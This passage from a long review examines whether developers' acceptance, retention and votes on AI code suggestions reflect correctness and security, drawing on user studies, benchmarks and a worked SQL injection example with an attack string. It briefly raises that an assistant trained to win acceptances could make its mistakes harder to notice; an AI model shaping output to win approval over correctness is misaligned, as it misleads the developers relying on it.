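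Ranking the models by retention matched their ranking by time more closely than ranking them by acceptance rate did. The researchers checked the participant's code 15, 30 and 60 seconds after each acceptance and counted the suggestion as retained only if it was unchanged. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. But people who accept only one suggestion in twenty are probably choosing carefully, which raises retention whatever the model. The result for CodeLlama-34b also rests on fewer than 100 acceptances if the three models made similar numbers of suggestions. And participants would have kept a larger share of all the suggestions shown from CodeLlama-34b than from CodeLlama-7b only if its accepted suggestions survived at least 1.8 times as often.

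The models differed in how long tasks took, but the number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between groups. Because every completed program had passed the hidden tests, the experiment can't show whether a model with a higher acceptance rate leaves more errors in code that people believe is finished. It also did not measure security.

### Rankings from code editors

Researchers who study developers' everyday work can seldom set a fixed task or run hidden tests, so they compare users' choices with benchmark scores. Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models for Code Completion*, offered developers a free plug-in called Code4Me. It used three small models to complete the current line and listed their completions in shuffled order among the editor's own suggestions. About 1,200 people used it between June 2022 and July 2023 and accepted 4.91% of completions on average.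 The researchers compared each completion with the line as it stood 30 seconds later, without running the code. They scored the match with ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100.

A model called InCoder had the highest acceptance rate and the greatest overlap. When the researchers tested the three models on finished code from a standard dataset, the models ranked in the same order by overlap as in real use. Chance would produce the same order one time in six. However, the dataset poorly predicted the size of the scores in real use. InCoder scored more than 60 on the dataset but never exceeded 40 in any language in real use.

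The models' predictions were about as accurate in Python as in Java, but developers accepted more of them in Java. Izadi and colleagues suggest this is because Java takes more typing, so a completion saves more work.

Accepted completions mostly scored between 50 and 80, compared with 20 to 40 for all completions. This is some evidence that developers picked the better ones, although accepting a completion also puts it into the line the researchers used for comparison. Developers also passed over many good completions. In a sample of 1,690 requests the researchers examined by hand, 605 completions matched the final line exactly even though the developer had not accepted them. Some developers may have typed the line themselves or taken the same text from a competing tool.

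*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected direct comparisons between newer models. Its editor extension showed completions from two models, one above the other in random order. It waited until both were ready, so neither had the advantage of appearing first. Developers could accept either completion or ignore both and keep typing. Over three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices among ten models. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest.

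This ranking had almost no correlation with the models' order on three coding benchmarks (rank correlations of 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10). It correlated more strongly (0.62) with the ranking for coding questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the replies of two anonymous chatbots. But with ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard, so even 0.62 falls slightly short. The correlations near zero don't rule out moderate agreement either. The five models in the middle of the ranking were also close enough in strength that more votes could easily change their order.

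Chi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the work people were doing. Only 18% of their users' tasks were algorithmic problems of the kind that make up many benchmarks. Between those tasks and work on websites and servers, 28 of the 90 head-to-head win rates differed by more than 16.6 percentage points. Only six differed by that much between Python and other languages. Small models tended to do better on benchmarks than with users, perhaps because they were trained too heavily on competition-style problems. If so, a high benchmark score would overstate how well a model handles ordinary work, and users would be right to prefer another.

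### Rankings of coding agents

Users don't press Tab to accept a coding agent's edits, so the closest successor to these studies collected ratings instead. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the model behind OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and invited users to rate each piece of work out of five stars. Across all their experiments, about 15,000 people used the agent, and they rated 1,747 sessions, roughly 5% of the total.

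Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it also beat on four of seven benchmarks. They rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 led on six of the seven. They also pushed code (sent it to a shared repository) 16% less often with GPT-5. The table shows how GPT-5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4 on each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Difference in user ratings | Difference in benchmark score |
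|---|---|---|
| Repairing failed automatic builds and checks | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing reported problems in a codebase | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Writing tests | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing programs from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

Users preferred GPT-5 on the first three kinds of task, where running a test or a build often gives a clear answer, and it also had the higher benchmark scores there. User preferences and benchmark scores differed on vague requests, research and new programs, where users have more to decide about what they want. This pattern is only suggestive, because a row may be based on as few as 35 ratings. Chen and colleagues report a weak negative correlation between the two columns (−0.18 in their table, −0.11 in their text), but the figures in that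 table give about +0.3. With seven rows, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. Users' overall preference for the model with the lower benchmark scores is better supported.

Speed can also affect how users rank agents. In Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by the votes of people using the company's code editor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished above the newer GPT-5.5, and Gemini 3 Flash above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gaps are small. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 36-point lead over GPT-5.5 means, on the usual scale for such ratings, that it won about 55% of direct comparisons. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* explains that users may vote for a model that finishes first and is good enough, without waiting for the other. The votes are a reasonable measure of which agent people like working with, but a fast model can win without writing more correct code.

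### Whether benchmarks are a fair yardstick

Someone who trusts users' choices can reply, with good reason, that these disagreements count against the benchmarks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The top two entries each solved 396. The top ten all solved the same 285 and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 problems separated them. Results also depended on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Entries using the same model with different scaffolds differed by up to 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty entries spanned only 8.8. If a benchmark can't rank the leading systems, its disagreement with users is weak evidence against the users' ranking.

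Benchmarks also leave out things that users reasonably care about. Most give no credit for nearly correct code, which the programmers in Dibia and colleagues' study often found useful. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 31 models on whether their code passed tests and whether it followed instructions on matters such as line length and documentation format. They compared the results with a ranking based on more than 800,000 votes on coding questions at LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). A blend of the two scores matched the voters' ranking better than either score alone. Because the researchers chose the blend's weights to fit those same votes, it was bound to match at least as well as either score, but they report that it did clearly better. Following instructions was a better guide to the voters' ranking than passing tests on everyday programming tasks, but a worse one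 on contest problems.

People and benchmarks agree more when people judge carefully and the benchmark resembles the task. *WebCraftBench* (2026) scores web applications automatically, and its scores favoured the same application as human voters in 168 of 197 pairs, or 85%. Most disagreements involved pairs with similar scores. Six reviewers had first checked and corrected the votes, whereas Copilot Arena's users took a median of seven seconds to choose. In *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), people voted after running the code, and their ranking of models had a correlation of 0.43 with one of the benchmarks used in the Copilot Arena study.

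The reply weakens the evidence against acceptance but provides no evidence that developers choose the more correct assistant. It also doesn't apply to the central result of RealHumanEval, which measured how long people took to write code that passed hidden tests. In that study, HumanEval scores ranked the three main models in the same order as the time they saved, but acceptance did not. Still, HumanEval scores were a poor guide to how much the models helped. GPT-3.5's chat version scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b's but brought only that uncertain 8.3% gain in speed, and people were not significantly faster with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. On algorithmic problems, most of which came from HumanEval, people with an assistant took 11.4% longer than people without one.

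Some vendors have responded by building benchmarks closer to their users' work. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes CursorBench, which takes its tasks from sessions by Cursor's own engineers, and reports that it matches developers' outcomes better than public benchmarks do. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor built it after noticing that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. Both are company accounts, though the approach is sensible and may well help Cursor choose models its users will like. But if a vendor adjusts a benchmark until it agrees with developers' reactions, the benchmark will tend to miss the same problems they miss, and its agreement with them is no longer independent evidence that the code is correct.

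## Whether developers notice wrong suggestions

Acceptance is a useful sign of correctness only if users accept a much larger share of correct suggestions (*a* in the formulas given earlier) than of wrong ones (*b*). Telemetry records neither share, so researchers have to watch people check code, or plant errors and see who accepts them.

### What checking involves

To check a suggestion, a developer has to remember what the code is supposed to do, work out what the suggestion does, and think of inputs for which the two differ. They also have to decide how much of this checking to do before accepting the suggestion.

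*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives an example of how hard it can be to notice a wrong suggestion. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. An AI-written check on its result compares each number *i* with each number *j*, provided that *i* and *j* differ. Because *i* and *j* are the numbers themselves and not their positions in the list, the check wrongly skips separate entries that are equal. The condition, however, looks like the usual way to avoid comparing an entry with itself, and most readers will see the error only if they think of trying a list with a repeated number.

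*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways of checking code that an earlier study of Copilot users identified: reading the code, running it, relying on the editor's automatic checks, looking up documentation, and matching the code against familiar patterns. Pattern matching is the quickest, but language models are very good at producing code that looks familiar, whether or not it is right. Määttä and colleagues also point out that code is harder to understand when someone else wrote it, and that AI bugs can differ from human ones. A developer's sense of where colleagues usually make mistakes may therefore be less help.

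Longer suggestions are also harder to check. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews in which programmers struggled to read and debug Copilot's longer suggestions. It also cites an eye-tracking study by Al Madi, which found that AI code was about as complex and readable as human code, but that people's eyes stopped at fewer places in it. Developers have to look things up when code is unfamiliar, and people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort, according to research cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). So developers may check unfamiliar code the least.

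### Accepting first and checking later

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), mentioned earlier, gives the most detailed account of when programmers check suggestions. In the study, 21 programmers each did a short task with the August 2022 version of Copilot, then labelled recordings of their own sessions. They spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code.

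In 61 of about 350 acceptances, roughly one in six, the programmers reported accepting a suggestion they hadn't fully verified but planned to check later. Some wanted to see the code with syntax highlighting instead of in grey. Others were receiving a block of code one line at a time, and a line is hard to judge when it calls a function Copilot hasn't written yet. Length doesn't seem to have been the reason, since the suggestions they put off checking were about as long as the ones they checked first.

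Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking them, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. An acceptance could therefore mean that the programmer thought the code was right, or only that they wanted to look at it properly. When programmers postponed the check, the time between suggestion and keypress also left out most of the verification. The average verification time for these suggestions rose from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds once Mozannar and colleagues included what happened after the acceptance.

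They conclude that this habit inflates acceptance rates and recommend measuring retention instead, for example after ten minutes. Measuring retention would help account for errors that programmers find when they return to the code. But programmers returned immediately only 53% of the time, and nobody tested whether the code they left alone was correct.

### Planted errors in a classroom

Hutchison and colleagues built Clover partly to find out whether students look at the suggestions they accept. The 55 students had an hour to solve a standard Java exercise, with one-line suggestions from Google's Gemini 3 model. Clover occasionally suggested a line that contradicted what the student was trying to do, such as `count--` (subtract one) where a counter needed `count++` (add one). The researchers had not told the students about these lines. A student failed this "attention check" if Clover counted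 the line as accepted. Students who pressed Tab but corrected the line straight away still passed, because Clover did not count it as accepted.

| | Correlation with share of planted errors accepted | Correlation with tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions accepted with Tab | 0.73 | −0.10 |
| Average time before acting on a suggestion | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Number of times the student ran the code | positive | 0.26 |
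| Share of planted errors accepted | | −0.17 |

With 55 students, a correlation must be at least about 0.27 to be statistically distinguishable from zero by the usual standard. The 0.73 is far above that, and the 0.26 for running code is just below it.

The 0.73 correlation between how often students press Tab and how many planted errors they accept does not establish that frequent accepters can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, because anyone who accepts more of everything will accept more planted errors too. If every student accepted right and wrong lines at the same rate, with some students at 20% and others at 60%, the correlation would be close to 1. It would also be close to 1 if every student accepted wrong lines at a third of the rate for right ones, even though they would then be discriminating quite well. Some of the 0.73 also arises because a planted line accepted with Tab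 counts towards both figures.

A better measure would compare how often each student accepted planted lines with how often the same student accepted correct ones. Psychologists have a standard index for this, called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*)

*z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A student who accepts 84% of correct lines and 50% of wrong ones has a *d*′ of about 1, as does a student who accepts 50% of correct lines and 16% of wrong ones. They are equally good at telling the lines apart, but the first is much more willing to accept them. A student who accepts 60% of each has a *d*′ of 0. Clover's logs should contain most of the data needed to calculate *d*′, though someone would first have to check that the ordinary suggestions were correct.

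Students passed an average of 10.4 of the 26 tests. The 22 perfect scores reported earlier would give exactly that average if the other 33 students had scored zero, so it appears that nobody scored in between. The tests in effect measured only whether a student had a working program by the end of the hour. The correlations of −0.10 and −0.17 are therefore very weak evidence about whether accepted errors leave a finished program slightly wrong, which is the more worrying possibility.

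Students could also accept a planted error and still finish with full marks, because each run showed them which tests had failed. They ran their code 15.5 times on average, and those who ran it more often tended to fail more attention checks and spend less time on each suggestion. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the code to verify them. This is a sensible way to work when 26 tests are available, but Clover would record it as inattention. The link between running code and passing tests is harder to interpret, because students whose programs nearly work have more reason to run them.

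### When the student has the wrong idea

An eye-tracking study suggests that weaker students accept a larger share of AI suggestions. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 beginners write a short C++ program with Copilot and ChatGPT. All but one finished within the 35 minutes allowed, but about half ran into difficulties such as misunderstanding the problem or refusing to give up on a wrong solution. The paper reports that these students accepted 34.1% of suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% for the rest.

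The true gap is probably smaller. Those averages match the paper's figures for individual students only if the student who never finished is counted as having had no difficulties, but that student had five separate ones. Moving that student to the other group gives averages of 32.5% and 25.1%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people.

One student had to write a program about positive and negative numbers but thought the task was about even and odd ones. After the student had typed a little, Copilot began suggesting long blocks of code that solved the even-or-odd problem, and the student accepted nearly a whole program. When it failed, the student suspected a missing absolute value, then a variable with no starting value, then the spacing of the output. The student finally reread the task, saw the mistake, and had a correct program within three minutes. Checking the suggestions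 more closely would not have helped much, because they did what the student intended.

### How well programmers judge code

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, three-quarters of them software engineers. A quarter of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This is weak evidence of a high error rate, because someone who accepts thousands of suggestions will eventually accept a bad one even from an excellent assistant.

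Developers who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs (a correlation of −0.53) and were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). These answers come from the same questionnaire, so people who think of themselves as careful may have answered every question to fit that view. Experience seemed to matter only after many years. About one in ten developers with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with half of those with eight or more. It is less clear whether experienced developers also spot more errors. *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic* (Etsenake and Nagappan, 2024) reviewed 88 user studies and noted that 27 mixed novices with experts without checking whether expertise affected performance.

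Kaufman and Murali's experiment comes closer to measuring *a* and *b*. They showed 86 Python programmers, with a range of jobs and experience, short functions alongside AI-written assertions. An assertion stops the program if a condition doesn't hold, in this case a condition on the function's result. Each participant judged ten assertions, about half of them wrong, and rated their confidence. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

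In the terms used above, *a* is 74% and *b* is 51%, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.6. The programmers could barely tell correct lines from wrong ones. If 10% of an assistant's lines were wrong and programmers kept every line they judged to be correct, about 7% of the lines they kept would be wrong. They would also reject about a quarter of the correct lines.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary code. Assertions pack a lot of logic into one line, and Kaufman and Murali left out those with syntax errors or trivial logic errors, which are the easiest to spot. The assertions also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models make far fewer mistakes. But the mistakes that remain aren't necessarily easier to notice, and training an assistant to win acceptances could make them harder to notice. In a follow-up study, ten programmers who thought aloud often compared each part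 of an assertion with the function's description. A programmer checking this way could easily miss a condition that mentions the right things but gets one of them slightly wrong. Security studies have found similar misplaced confidence.

Small errors are much less of an obstacle once people know that something is wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) put bugs into otherwise correct AI code given to 917 students in a C programming course. They had warned the students to expect mistakes, and failing tests showed that the code didn't work. Students were more likely to fix these planted bugs at the next attempt than errors caused by their own unclear requests. The experiment suggests that noticing a small bug is often harder than fixing it, though it can't show how many bugs the students would have noticed unaided.

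Developers may not review a coding agent's code at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. Of those with any recorded review, 59% had comments only from other agents. People commented on about 5,350 pull requests, or roughly one in six of all those examined, although maintainers may have read many others without commenting.

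### What helps people notice

One remedy is to mark the code most likely to be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer worked on three short Python tasks, each starting from a flawed suggestion by a 2022 version of Codex. One method highlighted the tokens (words or fragments of code) that Codex had given the lowest probability when generating them. The other highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to change, which the researchers found by first asking nine other people to repair the same suggestions.

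| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting code to which the model assigned low probability gave no measurable benefit. A model may assign low probability to a variable name because several names would work, and high probability to a line that is wrong. Highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit worked better. They added significantly less code than without highlights and finished significantly faster than with the probability highlights. The speed advantage over no highlights was less certain (*p* = 0.066), and the difference in tests passed was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.145).

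Even this is close to a best case, since the second method relied on people who had already repaired the same code. A tool that learns from people's edits will also tend to leave unmarked whatever those people overlooked. In one task, deleting a highlighted zero made the code pass every test but left it wrong for one unusual input. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight stopped there, as did three of ten and two of eleven in the other groups. These numbers are too small to show that the highlight misled anyone.

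Newer research tries to predict errors without needing someone to fix the code first. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a GPT-4o program whose only error was a comparison sign, and aims to direct programmers to that spot. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes picking out a few faulty lines among many correct ones as much harder than estimating whether a whole answer is right. *HiLDe* (2025) presents a tool that shows alternatives for the uncertain tokens and explains how they differ, so the programmer can at least see what the doubt is about.

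Explanations can backfire, though. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, adding a comment that described the assertion did not help overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, and more confident with poor comments than with none (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). More detailed explanations may encourage some scepticism. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), engineers voiced doubts about the AI's reasoning only when they had the most detailed explanations, and even then rarely.

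Using a second AI as a reviewer currently looks more promising than either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on past bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Counting its top five comments on each pull request, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. The second figure matters more here because those bugs had already got past any checks the project had. The benefit to developers will depend on how many of the five comments are false alarms, since developers who get used to skimming the comments may miss a useful one.

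## Whether running the code closes the feedback loop

Developers who overlook an error when they accept a suggestion may still find it when they run the program. Some of Clover's students seem to have counted on this. If a run exposes the error and the developer then deletes or rewrites the suggestion, the retention rate will reflect the error even though the acceptance rate didn't. The correctness view holds only if this happens for most errors. It does happen for errors that stop a program from working, but developers can run and keep vulnerable code without any sign of the flaw appearing in the telemetry.

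### How an error becomes a signal

Four things have to happen before telemetry counts against a flawed suggestion. The flaw has to cause a symptom, such as a crash or a wrong number. Someone has to trigger the symptom while the product is still tracking the suggestion, which may be for ten minutes or, for Anthropic's count of merged lines, a few weeks. The developer has to trace the symptom to the suggested code and not to their own code or bad data. Finally, the correction has to change something the telemetry records.

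The odds that running the code will reveal a flaw differ considerably among a missing bracket, a delivery calculator that gives the wrong date around 29 February, and an SQL injection flaw.

| | Missing bracket | Wrong date in leap years | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | The program won't start | A date is one day off | Usually none in normal use |
| Trigger | Any run | An order in late February of a leap year | Input written as an attack |
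| Timing | Within seconds | Possibly years later | When someone attacks or audits the program |
| Tracing | The editor marks the line | Someone who knows the right date has to find the calculation | Someone has to notice the attack and find the line that let it in |
| Record | An edit or deletion soon after acceptance | Probably nothing, because tracking has ended | Probably nothing, because tracking has ended |

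Trying more inputs helps catch the leap-year error. If a flaw affects one input in a thousand and a developer tries 20 inputs at random, the chance of hitting it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With a thousand inputs, the chance rises to 63%. Good testers do better because they deliberately try cases such as leap years and empty lists. For a vulnerability, though, the share of ordinary inputs that trigger it hardly matters, because an attacker may type an attack on the first visit even if thousands of customers have used the program without ever typing one.

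Coding agents make tracing harder because they can change hundreds of lines at once. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, a 2026 experiment on 400 AI-generated web applications, points out that when an agent delivers a whole application, its defaults for logins and input checks determine how secure the application is, and often no one reads that code.

Even a correction made promptly can be missing from the data. Changing `>` to `>=` may fix a serious bug, but it adds only one character, so the 2022 Copilot study would still have counted the suggestion as "mostly unchanged" unless it was only a few characters long.

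### Two versions of a database lookup

Suppose a developer is building a tool for a shop and wants a function that finds orders by the customer's surname. The assistant suggests this line:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")
```

When the developer enters Smith, the program queries the database for orders where the surname is 'Smith' and shows Smith's orders. Tests with Smith and Jones pass. But a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders.

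A parameterised query avoids this by sending the command and the surname separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

The database now treats anything the visitor types as a surname, however strange. For Smith and Jones, the two versions return the same orders. Telemetry for either version would show that the developer accepted the suggestion, left it unchanged for ten minutes and committed it.

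The unsafe version has one harmless symptom. The query fails with an error for a customer called O'Brien, because the apostrophe also closes the quotation early. A developer who happens to test that name might look into the error and discover the vulnerability. A lookup by order number normally has no quotation marks around the number, and no customer's order number would reveal the flaw.

The secure suggestion can even look worse than the insecure one in telemetry. Some Python database libraries expect `?` as the placeholder in a parameterised query, and others expect `%s`. If the assistant picks the wrong one, the query fails on its first run and the developer has to edit it. The telemetry would then show a correction to the secure suggestion but none to the insecure one.

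Current models usually write the safe version of this particular query, as Veracode's tests, described below, show, but they may do so less often when a project's existing code is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that, in C and C++ projects, every agent tested did worse on a combined measure of working and secure code when the code around the task was insecure. If the same is true of database code, agents will tend to add more unsafe queries to projects that already have many, where a new one looks normal to a reviewer.

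### What people learn from running code

A program's final output may not reveal an error, even when the developer has triggered it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues built a Python editor that shows the values of variables beside each line and updates them as the programmer types. They tested it with 17 people, mostly students. Eight had the live values, while the other nine had to press a Run button and add print statements to see what was happening inside the program.

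For two of the tasks, everyone chose from the same five AI suggestions, which came from Copilot and an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically, and none of the five suggestions was fully correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs, and two of the five were correct.

Three of the nine people without live values submitted a wrong letter-pair program that they believed was right, which Ferdowsi and colleagues call over-reliance. Three of the nine ran out of time on the dogs task before working out which suggestions to trust, which they call under-reliance. None of the eight people with live values did either. The difference is not statistically significant on either task (*p* = 0.206 for each). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine failed at least one,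 and the same test on that comparison gives *p* of about 0.03. This is encouraging, but combining the tasks after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Two of the three people who over-relied on the AI had run the code. Their test text contained a tie, which triggered the flaw, but the program returned a pair of letters that looked as reasonable as the right pair. One of the two people had also believed a comment in the code claiming that it resolved ties alphabetically. People can recognize a wrong answer only if they know, or can work out, the right one. Five of the eight people with live values found the problem because they could see two pairs with the same count. Only one person without live values found it by looking at intermediate results.

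People with live values also spent less of their time looking at the suggestion panel, 14% against 30% on the dogs task. Spending less time there is reasonable for a table someone will analyse once, but it would be a mistake for the database lookup, where the flaw is visible in the code but the live values for Smith would show a normal query.

Like Ferdowsi and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to run code to judge it well, but they measured which code people preferred rather than whether people judged it correctly. Their website, BigCodeArena, runs programs from two anonymous models side by side and shows them only when both are ready. Users can use the programs and edit the code before voting. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations of at least two turns in which the code had run.

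Two experienced programmers later judged a random sample of 470 of these comparisons without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). But the programmers were also giving preferences, with at most ten minutes per comparison, and the researchers did not check the winning programs with a test suite.

No one voted on the same programs without running them either, so the votes don't show how much execution changes people's minds. The closest evidence comes from 15 AI models that predicted the votes, first from the code alone and then from the code plus screenshots or other output. Thirteen of them predicted more accurately with the output. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.3% overall, and from 55.0% to 71.8% on diagrams, where mistakes are often obvious at a glance. Since the voters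 had also seen the output, this shows that output influences preferences, but not that people who see it choose the more correct program.

BigCodeArena's users rarely ran the programs for long. About 72% of recorded interactions lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In one example, a user asked for an event planner, filled in the form with a placeholder event to see whether it worked, and then complained that the page looked boring. A test like this can reveal a broken button, but not whether unauthorized people can read the guest list.

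### Working code that fails security tests

To find out how much insecure code gets past a successful run, researchers have to test the same code for both function and security. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, did this with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and accepting what the AI writes with little review.)

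The researchers started from real changes that had fixed a vulnerability. For each one, they took the version before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description. The description covered only what the feature should do, although a general instruction reminded agents to consider security. The project's existing tests then checked whether the feature worked, and the tests added with the original fix checked whether it was secure. People reviewed the security tests and rewrote those that demanded one particular implementation.

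The agents could run their code and use the results to improve it. The best performer, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a working feature for 57.0% of the tasks, but a working and secure one for only 11.8%. If a user had accepted every change that passed the functional tests, 79% of them would have been vulnerable.

One of those changes was to a password check in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The project's secure version runs a fake check when an account has no usable password, so that the reply takes about as long as it would for any other account. The agent's version replied immediately, and an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist. Here the flaw does cause a symptom in normal use, but only a slightly faster reply, which developers are unlikely to complain about.

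SusVibes shows that when a task contains a security pitfall, passing functional tests is little evidence that the code is secure. It doesn't measure what share of ordinary AI code is vulnerable, because every task contains a pitfall that has already led a human programmer to write vulnerable code, and much everyday code has no such pitfall.

Newer models do considerably better. Endor Labs, which sells code security tools, runs commercial agents on the SusVibes tasks. It leaves out a few tasks with unreasonably strict tests and gives no credit for fixes that an agent remembered from training or looked up. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the results as of September 2026. The column for working but insecure code is the difference between the two scores.

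| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 42.9% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% | 32.4% |

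Fable 5.1 is clearly better than Fable 5.0 on both function and security. But someone who accepted every change that passed the functional tests would have accepted more vulnerable changes from Fable 5.1, about 50 per 100 tasks compared with 41 from Fable 5.0, because many more of its changes passed. From the tests alone, they would see only that function had improved.

Security can improve much more than functionality, too. In April 2026, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed Cursor with GPT-5.5 at 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for code that was both working and secure, then the highest scores on each measure. Since then, the top score for working code has risen by about two points and the top score for working and secure code by more than 13. A user who relied on functional tests would hardly have noticed the security improvement.

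Haynes describes merging whatever passes the tests as roughly a coin flip. That is fair for these tasks but too pessimistic for ordinary changes, for the reason given earlier. Haynes also suggests that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly equal shares of secure changes because of "a property of the problem". But each share is based on about 150 working changes and could easily be eight points off, so the match may be chance.

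Secure and insecure code can differ only in the order of two lines, as a flaw in the compiler for the programming language Vyper shows. When a program assigned a list to itself, the compiler recorded the list's new length before copying its contents. A check that should have stopped the program from reading or writing beyond the end of the list then failed to do so. The fix was to copy the contents first. According to Haynes, every functional test in the project still passes with the two lines in the wrong order.

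Tests that distinguish the two versions can be expensive. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working changes, 67 were secure, and someone without the hidden security tests would have to review all 156 to find them. Haynes estimates that the review would cost about $7,800, assuming half an hour per change at $100 an hour, compared with $672 to generate the code. The half hour is a guess, and reviewers would miss some flaws, but these costs help explain why companies use acceptance records instead.

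### Veracode's stalled average

Veracode, another company that sells security testing, has published the best-known evidence that AI code has stopped getting more secure. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports a test in which a model completes 80 short functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with no instruction about security. The model can write each function securely or with one of four kinds of flaw. Veracode's own static analysis tool then checks for the flaw.

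The share of tasks without a detected flaw was 55% in the first report, in 2025, and again in spring 2026. It was 56% in July, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). By then, nearly all the code was syntactically valid. The series covers more than 100 models at four points over a year, according to Constantin's *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (2026).

The average hides a sharp split between the kinds of flaw:

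| Kind of flaw | Tasks without it, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers) | 15% |
| Log injection (a visitor's text creates false entries in a program's log) | 12% |

Models usually write safe database queries, perhaps because the safe pattern is so well known. Whether text needs cleaning before it goes into a web page or a log depends on where it came from and what the program has already done to it, and a short function may not contain that information. Static analysis can also raise false alarms here, because another part of the program might clean the text. The low scores therefore probably reflect both real mistakes and some flaws that wouldn't exist in a complete program.

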